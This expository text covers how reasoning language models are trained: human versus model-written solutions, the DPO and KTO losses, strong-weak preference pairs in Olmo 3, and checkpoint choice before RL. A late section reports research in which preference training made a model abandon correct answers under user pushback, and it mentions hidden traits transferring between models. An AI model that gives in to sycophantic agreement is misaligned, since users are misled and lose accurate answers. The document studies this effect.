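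Several simple explanations do not account for the better results from QwQ traces. In one variant, the traces averaged about 2,400 tokens, shorter than any of the human versions, and the student still scored 19.7%. With the ten most common phrases such as "but wait" removed, the student scored 18.7%. Problem difficulty made little difference, and neither did wrong answers in the QwQ traces. However, the researchers sampled 512 QwQ solutions per problem and could choose one with the right answer and a suitable length, an advantage the human data lacked.

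The result may not apply to small student models. When Du and colleagues trained 7- and 14-billion-parameter models on the QwQ traces, neither did better than a large model without reasoning training. Fifty examples were evidently too few for models of this size, regardless of who wrote the solutions.

Human working did better in an earlier experiment. Simonds and Lau (2024), in *REL*, fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on either 100 detailed worked solutions to AIME problems or up to 1,000 official ones. On the 2024 exam, the model scored 6.7% before training, 5.6% after training on 1,000 official solutions and 18.9% after training on the 100 worked ones. Each score covers three runs of 30 problems, so these are 6, 5 and 17 correct answers out of 90. The model's responses got shorter as it trained on more official solutions, whereas training on the worked solutions raised their average length from 826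 tokens to 2,152.

However, the worked solutions were only partly human. Simonds solved the problems aloud, and software transcribed his speech. In one recording, about a frog jumping between lily pads, he misreads the question, corrects himself and wonders whether there is a simpler method. GPT-4o mini and o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, then expanded the transcripts with more brainstorming and checking, and a person edited the result. If the human solution was wrong, the model kept the error, added a point where the solver notices it, and continued with reasoning from the official solution.

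The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because Simonds and Lau compared detailed working with polished solutions, while Du and colleagues compared it with traces from a reasoning model. Detailed working can be better training data than polished solutions and still be worse than those traces. The different comparisons don't explain why one student nearly tripled its score and the other gained almost nothing. The most likely reason is the part models played in writing the working. Editing by a model with no reasoning training also raised the scores of Du and colleagues' students. The students differed too, since GPT-4o mini already followed instructions and Qwen2.5-32B was a base model.

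It is also unclear whether small students benefit from this kind of data. Simonds and Lau used a fine-tuned GPT-4o to produce 2,000 more solutions in the same style and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on them. When asked how many times the letter R appears in "strawberry", the Llama model listed possible strategies, spelled out the word, checked its count twice and incorrectly answered two.

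### Why human solutions work less well

Researchers have proposed at least five causes, and most of the experiments change several of them at once.

The most obvious possible cause is that human-written solutions skip steps. *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (Mendes, Park and Ritter, 2026) calls these omissions didactic shortcuts. One expert geometry solution, for example, relies on an angle being acute without proving it. A trained reader fills the gap, but a student model learns to make the same jump. Skipped steps probably matter, but they can't be the whole cause, because Chandra and colleagues' paraphrases raised every score without adding detail. To isolate their effect, researchers would have to fill the gaps in human solutions without changing the rest of the wording.

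A polished write-up also omits the search that led to it, which helps to explain why even the teacher's write-ups did worse in mathematics than the full traces they came from. It can't explain the result with NuminaMath, since the teacher's write-ups omitted the search too and did much better. It is uncertain whether people can supply the missing search. Most of the human working in Du and colleagues' experiment was reconstructed, and someone who already knows the answer may not remember every failed idea.

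Du and colleagues blame mixed styles. Several people wrote the 50 human solutions, whereas one model wrote all the traces. In *REL*, a single person recorded all the working, which fits this explanation. But mixing traces from 11 models did no obvious harm in the experiment by Yang, Lai and colleagues. People may vary more than models do, and 50 examples give a student model little chance to adapt to several writers. None of these experiments varied only the number of writers.

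Of the proposed causes, the human solutions' low probability under the student has the most direct evidence. At the start of training, Gemma-2-2B's average loss per token was 0.86 on the human solutions to MATH and 0.57 on the teacher's correct ones. Paraphrasing brings human text closer to what the student would write, and Chandra and colleagues take the higher scores as support for this cause. But perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, fell only about 3%, from 3.996 to 3.873, while Gemma-2-9B's accuracy rose by 7 points. Having one model rewrite every solution also gives them all the same style and layout, so the paraphrasing test doesn't show whether the gain came from higher probability or greater consistency. Probability is clearly not enough by itself, since training on the teacher's deliberately bad solutions did harm.

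The number of solutions per problem is easier to rule out as a cause in the experiments by Chandra, Ren and Du and their colleagues. They all used one solution per problem from each source, and the human solutions still did worse. In other comparisons of human and model solutions, the number is often hard to control, as Yue, Madaan and colleagues (2024) point out in *HARP*, a collection of 5,409 American competition problems. A teacher model can write dozens of solutions to a problem, but the short-answer problems in HARP have only 2.14 human solutions each on average. Yue, Madaan and colleagues suggest using the collection to study the question.

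More solutions per problem can still help in practice, as they did in early work by Ho and colleagues. But when Du and colleagues kept the total at 50 QwQ traces, five solutions to each of 10 problems worked about as well as one solution to each of 50. Extra solutions seem to help mainly by enlarging the training set.

### Rewriting human solutions before training

If the form of human solutions is the problem, a model can rewrite them while keeping the mathematics. Mendes and colleagues' method, Distribution Aligned Imitation Learning (DAIL), does this without a stronger teacher. The student and the teacher are copies of the same model, but the teacher has the expert's solution in its prompt.

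For an ordinary instruction-tuned model, it was enough to ask the teacher to solve the problem as if it had not been given the expert's solution. Reasoning models kept mentioning the solution, and they checked their work less because they already had it. For these models, the student proposes each token, and the teacher replaces it only if the teacher's probability for it is below a threshold. This keeps the trace close to the student's normal reasoning while steering it towards the expert's method.

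Rewriting creates a new problem. A model that can see the answer may force a calculation to reach it, and Mendes and colleagues found that ordinary SFT on the rewritten traces made students reason worse on new problems. They therefore added a third copy of the model, which sees only the key intermediate results of the expert's solution and so tends to jump from one to the next. If $p_\theta$, $q$ and $n$ are the next-token probabilities of the student, the teacher and this third copy, training minimises

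$$\sum_t \Big[\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,q) - \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,n)\Big], \qquad 0 \le \gamma \le 1,$$

with the sum taken over the positions in the rewritten trace. For $\gamma$ below 1, the student's best probabilities at each position are proportional to $(q/n^{\gamma})^{1/(1-\gamma)}$. Suppose that the teacher gives a probability of 0.5 each to deriving the next result and to simply stating it, while the third copy gives 0.2 to deriving it and 0.8 to stating it. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the student should derive the result 80% of the time. A step that looks attractive only to a model that already knows the answer loses probability.

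Mendes and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 417 past AIME problems that it had failed in all 32 attempts, using solutions written by the Art of Problem Solving community. They also trained 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on 669 olympiad proofs by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. The headline gain from their method, DAIL, was an improvement of up to 31% in pass@128, not pass@1, and the gains extended to GPQA Diamond. Students matched or beat the original models with half as many tokens. RL on the same AIME problems lowered pass@k, since a model that never succeeds gets no useful reward.

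This is the best evidence so far that human solutions can improve a model that already reasons at length, but it doesn't show that human solutions are better than a strong teacher's traces. A strong reasoning model could now solve most of those AIME problems, so a developer with access to one could sample its solutions instead. The method is more useful for problems that no available teacher can solve, or for proofs, which have no final answer to check.

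Human solutions may also contain ideas that models rarely use. *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model solutions to 4,895 competition problems. People relied more on symmetry, invariants and extra lines drawn in a diagram, while models more often used algebra and coordinates. The difference was largest in geometry and much smaller in algebra and number theory.

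They then gave individual strategies as hints to Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student. Hints about similar triangles or prime factorisation worked better when they came from human solutions, while hints about coordinates or splitting into cases worked better when they came from models. A developer might therefore want both sources, but hints in a prompt can have different effects from training examples. Liu and colleagues found that replacing human solutions with GPT-4's in the prompt gave no consistent advantage, although it mattered in fine-tuning.

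### What people still supply

Even when a model writes every solution, people supply much of the other material. Most of the large mathematics sets start from problems that people wrote for contests and forums. People usually provide the reference answers too, and they write many of the tests that check programs. *HARP* drops a problem if two of its human solutions give different answers.

Human-written problems are the easiest part of the training data to replace. *FLAMES* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter student on 50,000 problems written by one model and solved by another. Changing the model that wrote the problems lowered the student's MATH score by 1.5 points, while changing the model that solved them lowered it by 7.1. On GSM8K, changing the solver raised the score by 2.6 points, so the choice of solver matters most on harder problems. Guha and colleagues found no clear advantage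 for questions written by people.

The teacher's own knowledge is harder to replace, because it comes largely from human text. Yue, Madaan and colleagues noticed that Llama models attempting the hardest problems often switched to the right answer without justification. They suspect that the models had seen the problems and solutions in pretraining. Models may also need human examples after pretraining to learn some strategies. In *REL*, models tried a simpler version of a problem first only if human-written solutions had shown them how, and generating more solutions automatically never produced new strategies.

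Once a teacher model exists, its solutions are cheaper than commissioned expert ones. Mendes and colleagues say a single expert solution to a very hard problem can cost $1,000 or more. At $1,000 each, their 669 proofs would have cost $669,000 to commission, though Chen had already published them and gave permission for their use. The roughly $294,000 that DeepSeek spent on training R1 would pay for about 294 such solutions, far fewer than the traces in its students' training data. That comparison leaves out the costs of pretraining and sampling, and existing forum solutions cost almost nothing to collect. It is hard to justify commissioning experts to solve problems that a teacher can already solve. Their time is better spent on problems that the teacher fails, with a model rewriting their solutions before training.

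## Preference optimisation after fine-tuning

The solutions in a fine-tuning set are all examples to copy, but preference optimisation also uses examples to avoid. The developer collects pairs of solutions to the same problem, marks one in each pair as chosen and the other as rejected, and trains the student to make the chosen solution more likely relative to the rejected one.

A rejected solution is most useful when the student wrote it. For example, a student may tend to count the identical yellow marbles in the earlier problem as different. The teacher's solutions rarely contain that mistake, so SFT lowers its probability only indirectly, by making other steps more likely. The student's failed attempt contains the mistake in its usual context, and preference training makes those tokens less likely there. On-policy distillation also corrects the student's own text, but it needs the teacher's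 probabilities, while preference optimisation needs only text and some way to decide which solution is better.

### The DPO and KTO losses

Rafailov and colleagues introduced the most common method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), in 2023. It compares the student with a frozen copy from before preference training, called the reference model. For any response $y$ to a problem $x$, let

$$r_\theta(y) = \log\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

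which is the change in the response's log-probability since training began. If $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r_\theta(y_c) - r_\theta(y_r)\,]\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how quickly the loss falls as the two responses move apart.

Before training, both changes are zero and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. If $\beta = 0.3$ and the chosen solution's log-probability rises by 1 while the rejected one's falls by 3, the difference is 4 and the loss drops to $-\log\sigma(1.2) \approx 0.26$. The loss would be the same if the chosen solution's log-probability fell by 2 and the rejected one's by 6, but the student would then be about 7 times less likely to write the chosen solution and about 400 times less likely to write the rejected one. The lost probability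 would go to responses outside the pair, which may be better or worse than either.

The usual repair is to add an SFT term for the chosen solution:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha \log p_\theta(y_c \mid x).$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the extra term falls by 0.1 when the chosen solution's log-probability rises by 1, and rises by 0.2 when that log-probability falls by 2. The loss is now 0.3 lower in the first case than in the second. *Step-KTO* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization, a method of this type in which the extra term stabilises training.

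Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed in 2024, does without pairs. Its name comes from two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses. Each solution has its own label, right or wrong, and with equal weights on the two kinds the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} 1 - \sigma\big(\beta\,(r_\theta(y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is right,} \\ 1 - \sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0 - r_\theta(y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

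Here $z_0$ is the KL divergence of the student from the reference model, which is the average of $r_\theta$ over the student's own responses. A correct solution therefore counts as a gain only if its probability has risen more than a typical response's.

KTO does distinguish between the two outcomes above. With $z_0 = 0$ and $\beta = 0.3$, the average loss over the two solutions is 0.36 when the right one becomes more likely and 0.39 when both become less likely. The second outcome has a higher loss than the first, but still less than the starting loss of 0.5, so KTO discourages it without ruling it out. KTO can also use problems on which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, whereas DPO needs one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem.

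Both methods normally label whole solutions, so training penalises the correct steps in a failed attempt along with the wrong ones. Lin and colleagues extended KTO so that the loss has a term for each step as well as one for the final answer. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model judges the steps. Their method raised accuracy on MATH500 from 53.4% to 63.2%.

### Orca-Math

*Orca-Math* (Mitra, Khanpour and colleagues, 2024), a Microsoft project on grade-school word problems, provides an early comparison of preference optimisation with plain imitation. The team used language models to expand about 36,000 existing problems into 200,000, and GPT-4-Turbo wrote one solution to each. The student model, Mistral-7B, trained on these solutions for one epoch and then made four attempts at every problem.

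GPT-4 compared the final answer of each attempt with that of the teacher, GPT-4-Turbo. Attempts that agreed became positives, along with the teacher's own solution, and the rest became negatives. The team paired every positive with every negative, so a problem with two right attempts, the teacher's solution and two wrong attempts gave $3 \times 2 = 6$ pairs. For each of the about 80,000 problems on which the student made no mistakes, the team used wrong attempts from four other problems as negatives. Nobody checked most of the teacher's answers, so a correct attempt could become a negative when the teacher was wrong.

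The table gives accuracy on the GSM8K test. Both preference methods used $\beta = 0.3$. The student generated new attempts before the second round of preference training.

| Training | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|
| SFT, one epoch | 79.9 |
| SFT, two epochs | 81.5 |
| SFT, three epochs | 80.4 |
| SFT, then DPO | 84.2 |
| SFT, then KTO | 85.1 |
| SFT, then KTO, then DPO | 84.9 |
| SFT, then KTO twice | 86.9 |

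The test has 1,319 problems, so two rounds of KTO solved about 71 more than the best SFT run. KTO's lead over DPO after one round is only 11 problems, which could easily be chance. Further training on the teacher's solutions had stopped helping by the third epoch, but the comparison with SFT is uneven because the preference runs also used 800,000 new attempts and GPT-4's grades for them.

Some of the gain came from the student's correct attempts. When Mitra and colleagues used only the teacher's solutions as positives, accuracy fell by 2.3 points with either method, to 82.0% for DPO and 82.8% for KTO. DPO then scored only half a point higher than two epochs of SFT. They did not report a control with further SFT on the student's own correct attempts, which would show how much of the gain requires negatives.

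The borrowed negatives mattered far more for DPO than for KTO. Without the 80,000 problems that the student always solved, DPO's score fell to 60.7%, nearly 20 points below its starting point, while KTO's hardly changed, at 85.2%. Over two rounds of KTO, leaving such problems out lowered the score by 1.4 points. Mitra and colleagues don't explain DPO's drop. DPO may have made both right and wrong solutions less likely, as in the calculation above, but they report no probabilities that would confirm this.

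Orca-Math's solutions were short and its problems easy by current standards. The final model beat the first SFT model by up to 3.7 points on four of six other sets of word problems. It gained nothing on the other two, and the first SFT model had already solved 98% of the problems in one of them. Stronger evidence has to come from student models that write long reasoning traces and still fail many problems.

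### Pairing a strong model with a weak one

Olmo 3 is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the data and intermediate models from every stage of training. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) began training the reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, with SFT on about 2.3 million examples, many with traces from QwQ-32B or R1. They then tried to improve a 7-billion-parameter development version with traces from Qwen3-32B. In one run the student imitated these traces, and in another it trained with DPO, using the same traces as chosen responses and traces from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B as rejected ones. They did not check which response was correct, because the larger model's response is usually better.

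| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | IFEval (%) | Average of ten tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (chosen) | 80.3 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 87.4 | 83.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B (rejected) | 11.2 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 62.3 | 35.1 |
| Student after SFT | 71.0 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 70.3 |
| + SFT on chosen traces | 61.0 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 | 64.5 |
| + DPO on pairs | 75.7 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 | 72.9 |

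Training the student to copy Qwen3-32B's traces lowered its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, by 12 points. Training it with DPO to prefer those traces to Qwen3-0.6B's raised the score by almost 6 points, but the student followed instructions less reliably afterwards.

Ettinger and colleagues suggest that further imitation hurt because the new traces were weaker than those the student had already seen. That is hard to reconcile with the table, in which Qwen3-32B beats the student on every test shown, as it does on the other six. The choice of prompts may be a better explanation. Mathematics problems make up less than a tenth of the preference prompts but more than a third of the SFT set, so further SFT moved the student towards other kinds of text. One poor SFT run also doesn't prove that further imitation can't help, and it might have helped with harder problems or a lower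 learning rate.

The pairs are based on the idea that a student can learn from the difference in quality between two responses even when neither is good. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested this on instruction-tuned Llama models in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. In two of the tests below, the chosen responses came from models weaker than the student. In the other, the student wrote the chosen responses and a smaller Llama model wrote the rejected ones. The scores are averages over eight general benchmarks.

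| Student and source of chosen responses | Before (%) | SFT on chosen (%) | DPO on pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, weaker models | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, weaker models | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, the student itself | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 |

SFT lowered every average, while DPO raised every one slightly. When Geng and colleagues swapped the labels in the last test, so that the student learned to prefer the smaller model's responses, its average fell to 63.2%. DPO's gains therefore depend on which model's responses the student learns to prefer, not merely on the extra round of training.

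A toy experiment shows the effect more clearly. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 5.9 bold section headings per answer. After SFT on answers with three headings, it averaged 4.4. After DPO on pairs in which the chosen answer had three headings and the rejected one had two, it averaged 81 and made almost every word a heading. The student had learned to use more headings rather than to aim for three. This explains how a student can outdo the models that wrote its pairs, but it also shows that the loss doesn't limit how far the student goes in the preferred direction.

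The method also worked in a full-scale training recipe. Tülu 3, an earlier model from the same institute, had been trained on preference data from models as large as 72 billion parameters, with GPT-4o as the judge at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues replaced the chosen responses with ones from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and the rejected responses with ones from the 1.5-billion-parameter version. The 8-billion-parameter student's average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2% to 63.4%, compared with 63.0% when trained on the original data.

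The student's rise from 31.2% to 42.6% on MATH could have come from learning from a stronger model, since the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scores 63.1%. The GSM8K result is better evidence of learning from weaker models. A Llama model that scored 75.7%, paired with a smaller one that scored 44.4%, raised the student's score from 76.0% to 81.5%.

### Why the difference can point the right way

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple model that sorts inputs into two classes. The student predicts class 1 with probability $\sigma(\theta \cdot x)$, and the gradient of the log-probability of a label $y$ is $(y - \sigma(\theta \cdot x))\,x$. If two teachers give the labels $y_c$ and $y_r$, the difference between their gradients is

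$$\big(y_c - \sigma(\theta \cdot x)\big)x - \big(y_r - \sigma(\theta \cdot x)\big)x = (y_c - y_r)\,x,$$

so the student's own prediction cancels out. Over many random inputs, this difference points on average along $u_c - u_r$, where $u_c$ and $u_r$ are the teachers' parameter vectors scaled to length 1. Let $u^*$ be the vector of a perfect classifier, and let $\alpha_c = u_c \cdot u^*$ and $\alpha_r = u_r \cdot u^*$ measure how closely each teacher agrees with it. Then

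$$(u_c - u_r)\cdot u^* = \alpha_c - \alpha_r,$$

which is positive whenever the chosen teacher is the better one, however bad both are.

Suppose the student's agreement with the perfect classifier is 0.6 and the teachers' are 0.3 and 0.1. Imitating the better teacher would eventually bring the student down to 0.3. Training on the difference between the teachers moves the student in the right direction, but each step also adds some of their errors. If those errors are unrelated to each other and to the student's, the student's agreement peaks at about 0.607, then falls below 0.6 after slightly more than twice the training needed to reach the peak. The proof relies on unrelated errors being nearly perpendicular when a model has many parameters, so the teachers' errors rarely reinforce the student's.

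Large models also do best with a limited amount of this training. In experiments on Olmo 3 Instruct, a version that answers without long reasoning, scores on a chat test and a logic test stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while the AIME score was still rising. Ettinger and colleagues therefore tune the number of pairs.

The difference in quality between the chosen and rejected responses also has to be large enough. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen2.5 models and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Students' gains grew with the average difference in rating up to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The absolute quality of the chosen responses mattered much less once they were as good as the student's own. Training on responses from the 72-billion-parameter model paired with those from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter one made the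 student worse. In those runs, the chosen and rejected responses both became less likely, which the DPO loss allows. Both were much better than what the student could write, so training was probably suppressing good behaviour.

Ettinger and colleagues had a similar failure with Olmo 3 Instruct. They updated an older preference recipe with stronger models and a newer judge, but the average score was no better than with the old data (55.4% against 55.5%). The responses were too uniformly good. Adding weaker models to the pool and always using the worst response as the rejected one raised the average to 57.4%. Surprisingly, adding more code pairs lowered scores on code benchmarks, so the subject of a pair does not reliably predict which skills it will improve.

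### Scores after each stage

The final Olmo 3 Think models went through SFT, then DPO, then RL. The table gives the score after each stage. The RL scores for the 32-billion-parameter model come from Olmo 3.1, an update with about three times as many RL steps.

| Benchmark | 7B: SFT / DPO / RL (%) | 32B: SFT / DPO / RL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 69.6 / 74.6 / 71.6 | 73.5 / 76.0 / 80.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 / 62.7 / 64.6 | 66.2 / 70.7 / 78.1 |
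| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 / 75.1 / 75.2 | 75.8 / 81.9 / 83.3 |
| GPQA | 45.8 / 48.6 / 46.2 | 55.7 / 57.6 / 56.7 |
| IFEval | 77.9 / 75.9 / 88.2 | 83.9 / 80.6 / 93.8 |

DPO accounts for nearly all of the smaller model's gain in programming and most of the larger one's. These gains of 6 to 7 points are far larger than the variation between repeated tests, which is about 0.3 points on LiveCodeBench. The GPQA gains are less certain because that score varies by about 1.5 points. Instruction following got slightly worse with DPO and then improved by 12 to 13 points with RL, which rewarded the models for obeying checkable instructions.

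DPO does not improve programming in every model. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct, it raised the 2024 AIME score from 6.7% to 23.5% but lowered the LiveCodeBench score from 20.0% to 18.8%.

Ettinger and colleagues also tested whether the 7-billion-parameter Think model needs DPO before RL. On ten benchmarks, it averaged 70.1% after SFT, 72.7% after SFT and DPO, 71.9% after SFT and 1,000 steps of RL, and 74.1% after all three. RL without DPO beat RL with DPO on only two benchmarks, IFEval and a logic test, by half a point or less. The averages come from a single round of testing, so the ordering is more reliable than the exact differences.

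After DPO, the model could also solve more AIME problems at least once in up to 32 attempts. If RL mostly turns occasional successes into reliable ones, as some of the research described earlier suggests, then RL after DPO could make the model reliable on more problems.

*Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning* (2025), a Microsoft report, found the same pattern in a smaller model, a 3.8-billion-parameter student trained with large-scale distillation, then DPO on sampled solutions, then RL. The student's pass@k on the 2024 AIME rose with DPO and again with RL, and the final model outperformed open reasoning models nearly twice its size. Developers can also skip the preference stage. Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-reasoning-plus went straight from SFT to RL, according to the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025). Its SFT used answers from OpenAI's o3-mini to more than 1.4 million prompts, and its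 RL used about 6,000 mathematics problems.

### When the same recipe lowers accuracy

The chip company AMD used the Olmo 3 preference data on a different kind of model, a mixture of experts called Instella-MoE, and at first made it worse. Most of the model's layers contain 64 small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to six of them, so only 2.8 billion of its 16 billion parameters are active for any one token. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) found in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* that DPO converged normally but left the model less accurate than it had been after SFT. The same recipe did not cause this loss in an ordinary model without experts.

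They traced the problem to load balancing, which adjusts the router so that all experts get a similar share of the work. They had set its strength for earlier stages, whose learning rates were more than a thousand times higher. With load balancing on during DPO, 54% of tokens went to a different top expert than before, compared with 5% with it off. Turning it off also eliminated the loss of accuracy.

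Liu, Ranjan and colleagues report that the repaired stage made responses more helpful and preserved reasoning. They don't claim that it improved reasoning, as preference optimisation had in Olmo 3. They then used RL only for instruction following, and used on-policy distillation to combine the result with the DPO model's other abilities. The final model averaged 73.2% on their benchmarks, compared with 72.0% for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think.

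### Unwanted differences between the two models

A student trained on pairs of responses can learn any consistent difference between the models that wrote them, including ones the developer never considered. Length is one such difference, because larger models tend to write more. In a fifth of the strong-and-weak pairs for Olmo 3 Instruct, the chosen response was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. Ettinger and colleagues limited the difference to 100 tokens in the chat data. This lowered mathematics scores after DPO, but the model performed better after RL, perhaps because shorter responses made better use of RL's length limit.

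Sycophantic agreement, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user objects, is harder to spot. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured it in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct with 1,000 factual questions that the model answered correctly. After each answer they pushed back in one of 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a demand that the model admit its mistake. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO, and RL did not undo the increase.

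The choice of models caused this. Qwen3-32B gives in to pushback 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. A student trained only on pairs in which the larger model's response was preferred gave in 35% of the time, and one trained on the same pairs with the labels reversed gave in 0.6% of the time. Blank and colleagues then trained 15 students on pairs from other combinations of models. The quantity $\log(s_c/s_r)$, where $s_c$ and $s_r$ are the rates at which the chosen and rejected models give in, explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. One would expect such a ratio from the DPO loss, which also depends on a difference between log-probabilities.

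Reading the preference data would not have revealed that training on it increases sycophancy. Only 4% of the examples have more than one turn, and none shows a model abandoning a correct answer. Chosen responses endorse the user's opinion no more often than rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%). Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible had little effect on sycophancy. KTO and five other preference methods produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO, while SFT on the chosen responses alone produced less than half the increase.

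This resembles the hidden traits in subliminal learning, where the effect was usually weak unless teacher and student shared a starting model. In this case the effect was strong even though the teachers are Qwen models and the student is not, perhaps because the contrast between the two teachers amplified it.

Using a more varied set of models reduces the risk. The half of Olmo 3's preference data that came from a pool of 23 models, with GPT-4.1 choosing between responses, produced less than half the increase. Tülu 3, whose data came entirely from such a pool, became slightly less sycophantic during DPO, but its sycophancy rate more than doubled when Blank and colleagues retrained it on pairs from the two Qwen models. They did not test the Think models, so it is unknown whether long reasoning makes a student more or less sycophantic. Developers who pair a strong model with a weak one can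 at least test both for unwanted traits first.

### Which SFT model to start RL from

Developers usually save many versions of a student during SFT and must pick one for the later stages. Several studies suggest that a version's score only weakly predicts how well RL will work on it, so the highest-scoring version may not be the best choice.

*Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) compared accuracy before and after GRPO across many SFT set-ups and found no statistically significant correlation, though the set of runs was limited and a correlation may still exist. Every SFT set-up led to higher final accuracy than GRPO alone. Even SFT on eight corrupted examples that kept only the form of a solution led to a final accuracy of 69.3%. RL seems to need a student that sets out its reasoning in a usable form, and can then improve the content of that reasoning.

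The reasoning traces still have to match their problems. In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025), traces with wrong answers prepared students for RL about as well as correct traces on almost every task. When the researchers paired each problem with a trace for a different one, RL became extremely ineffective. The students had learned to write well-formed reasoning that ignored the question. SFT without RL shows a similar pattern.

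*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reports that training for more epochs on fewer examples raises SFT scores on benchmarks such as MATH500 without reliably improving results after RL. Simpler examples can inflate SFT scores in the same way. The advice to repeat a small set of traces many times comes from experiments that stopped after SFT, so it may not hold when RL follows. This result also fits Sheikh's finding that models trained on repeated solutions lose more when training continues on something else. A survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), cites work in which versions saved early in SFT were better starting points for RL than later ones.

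Luo and colleagues' students, however, did better in RL after training on more traces, so less SFT data is not always better. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that the amount of SFT also affects how strongly a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. Without SFT, the paper's measure of this dependence fell from about 0.1 to 0.05 during RL. With two or eight expert traces beforehand, it ended between 0.18 and 0.28, and with 64 or 512 it reached about 0.4. After enough SFT, models listed their intermediate results instead of restating the task, so another model could check the answer from the reasoning alone.

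A developer choosing which fine-tuned model to train further can test the candidates more directly with a short RL run from each than by comparing their SFT scores. If that takes too much computing time, Olmo 3's results suggest looking at pass@k as well as pass@1, since the model that solved more problems in 32 attempts was also the better one to train further.
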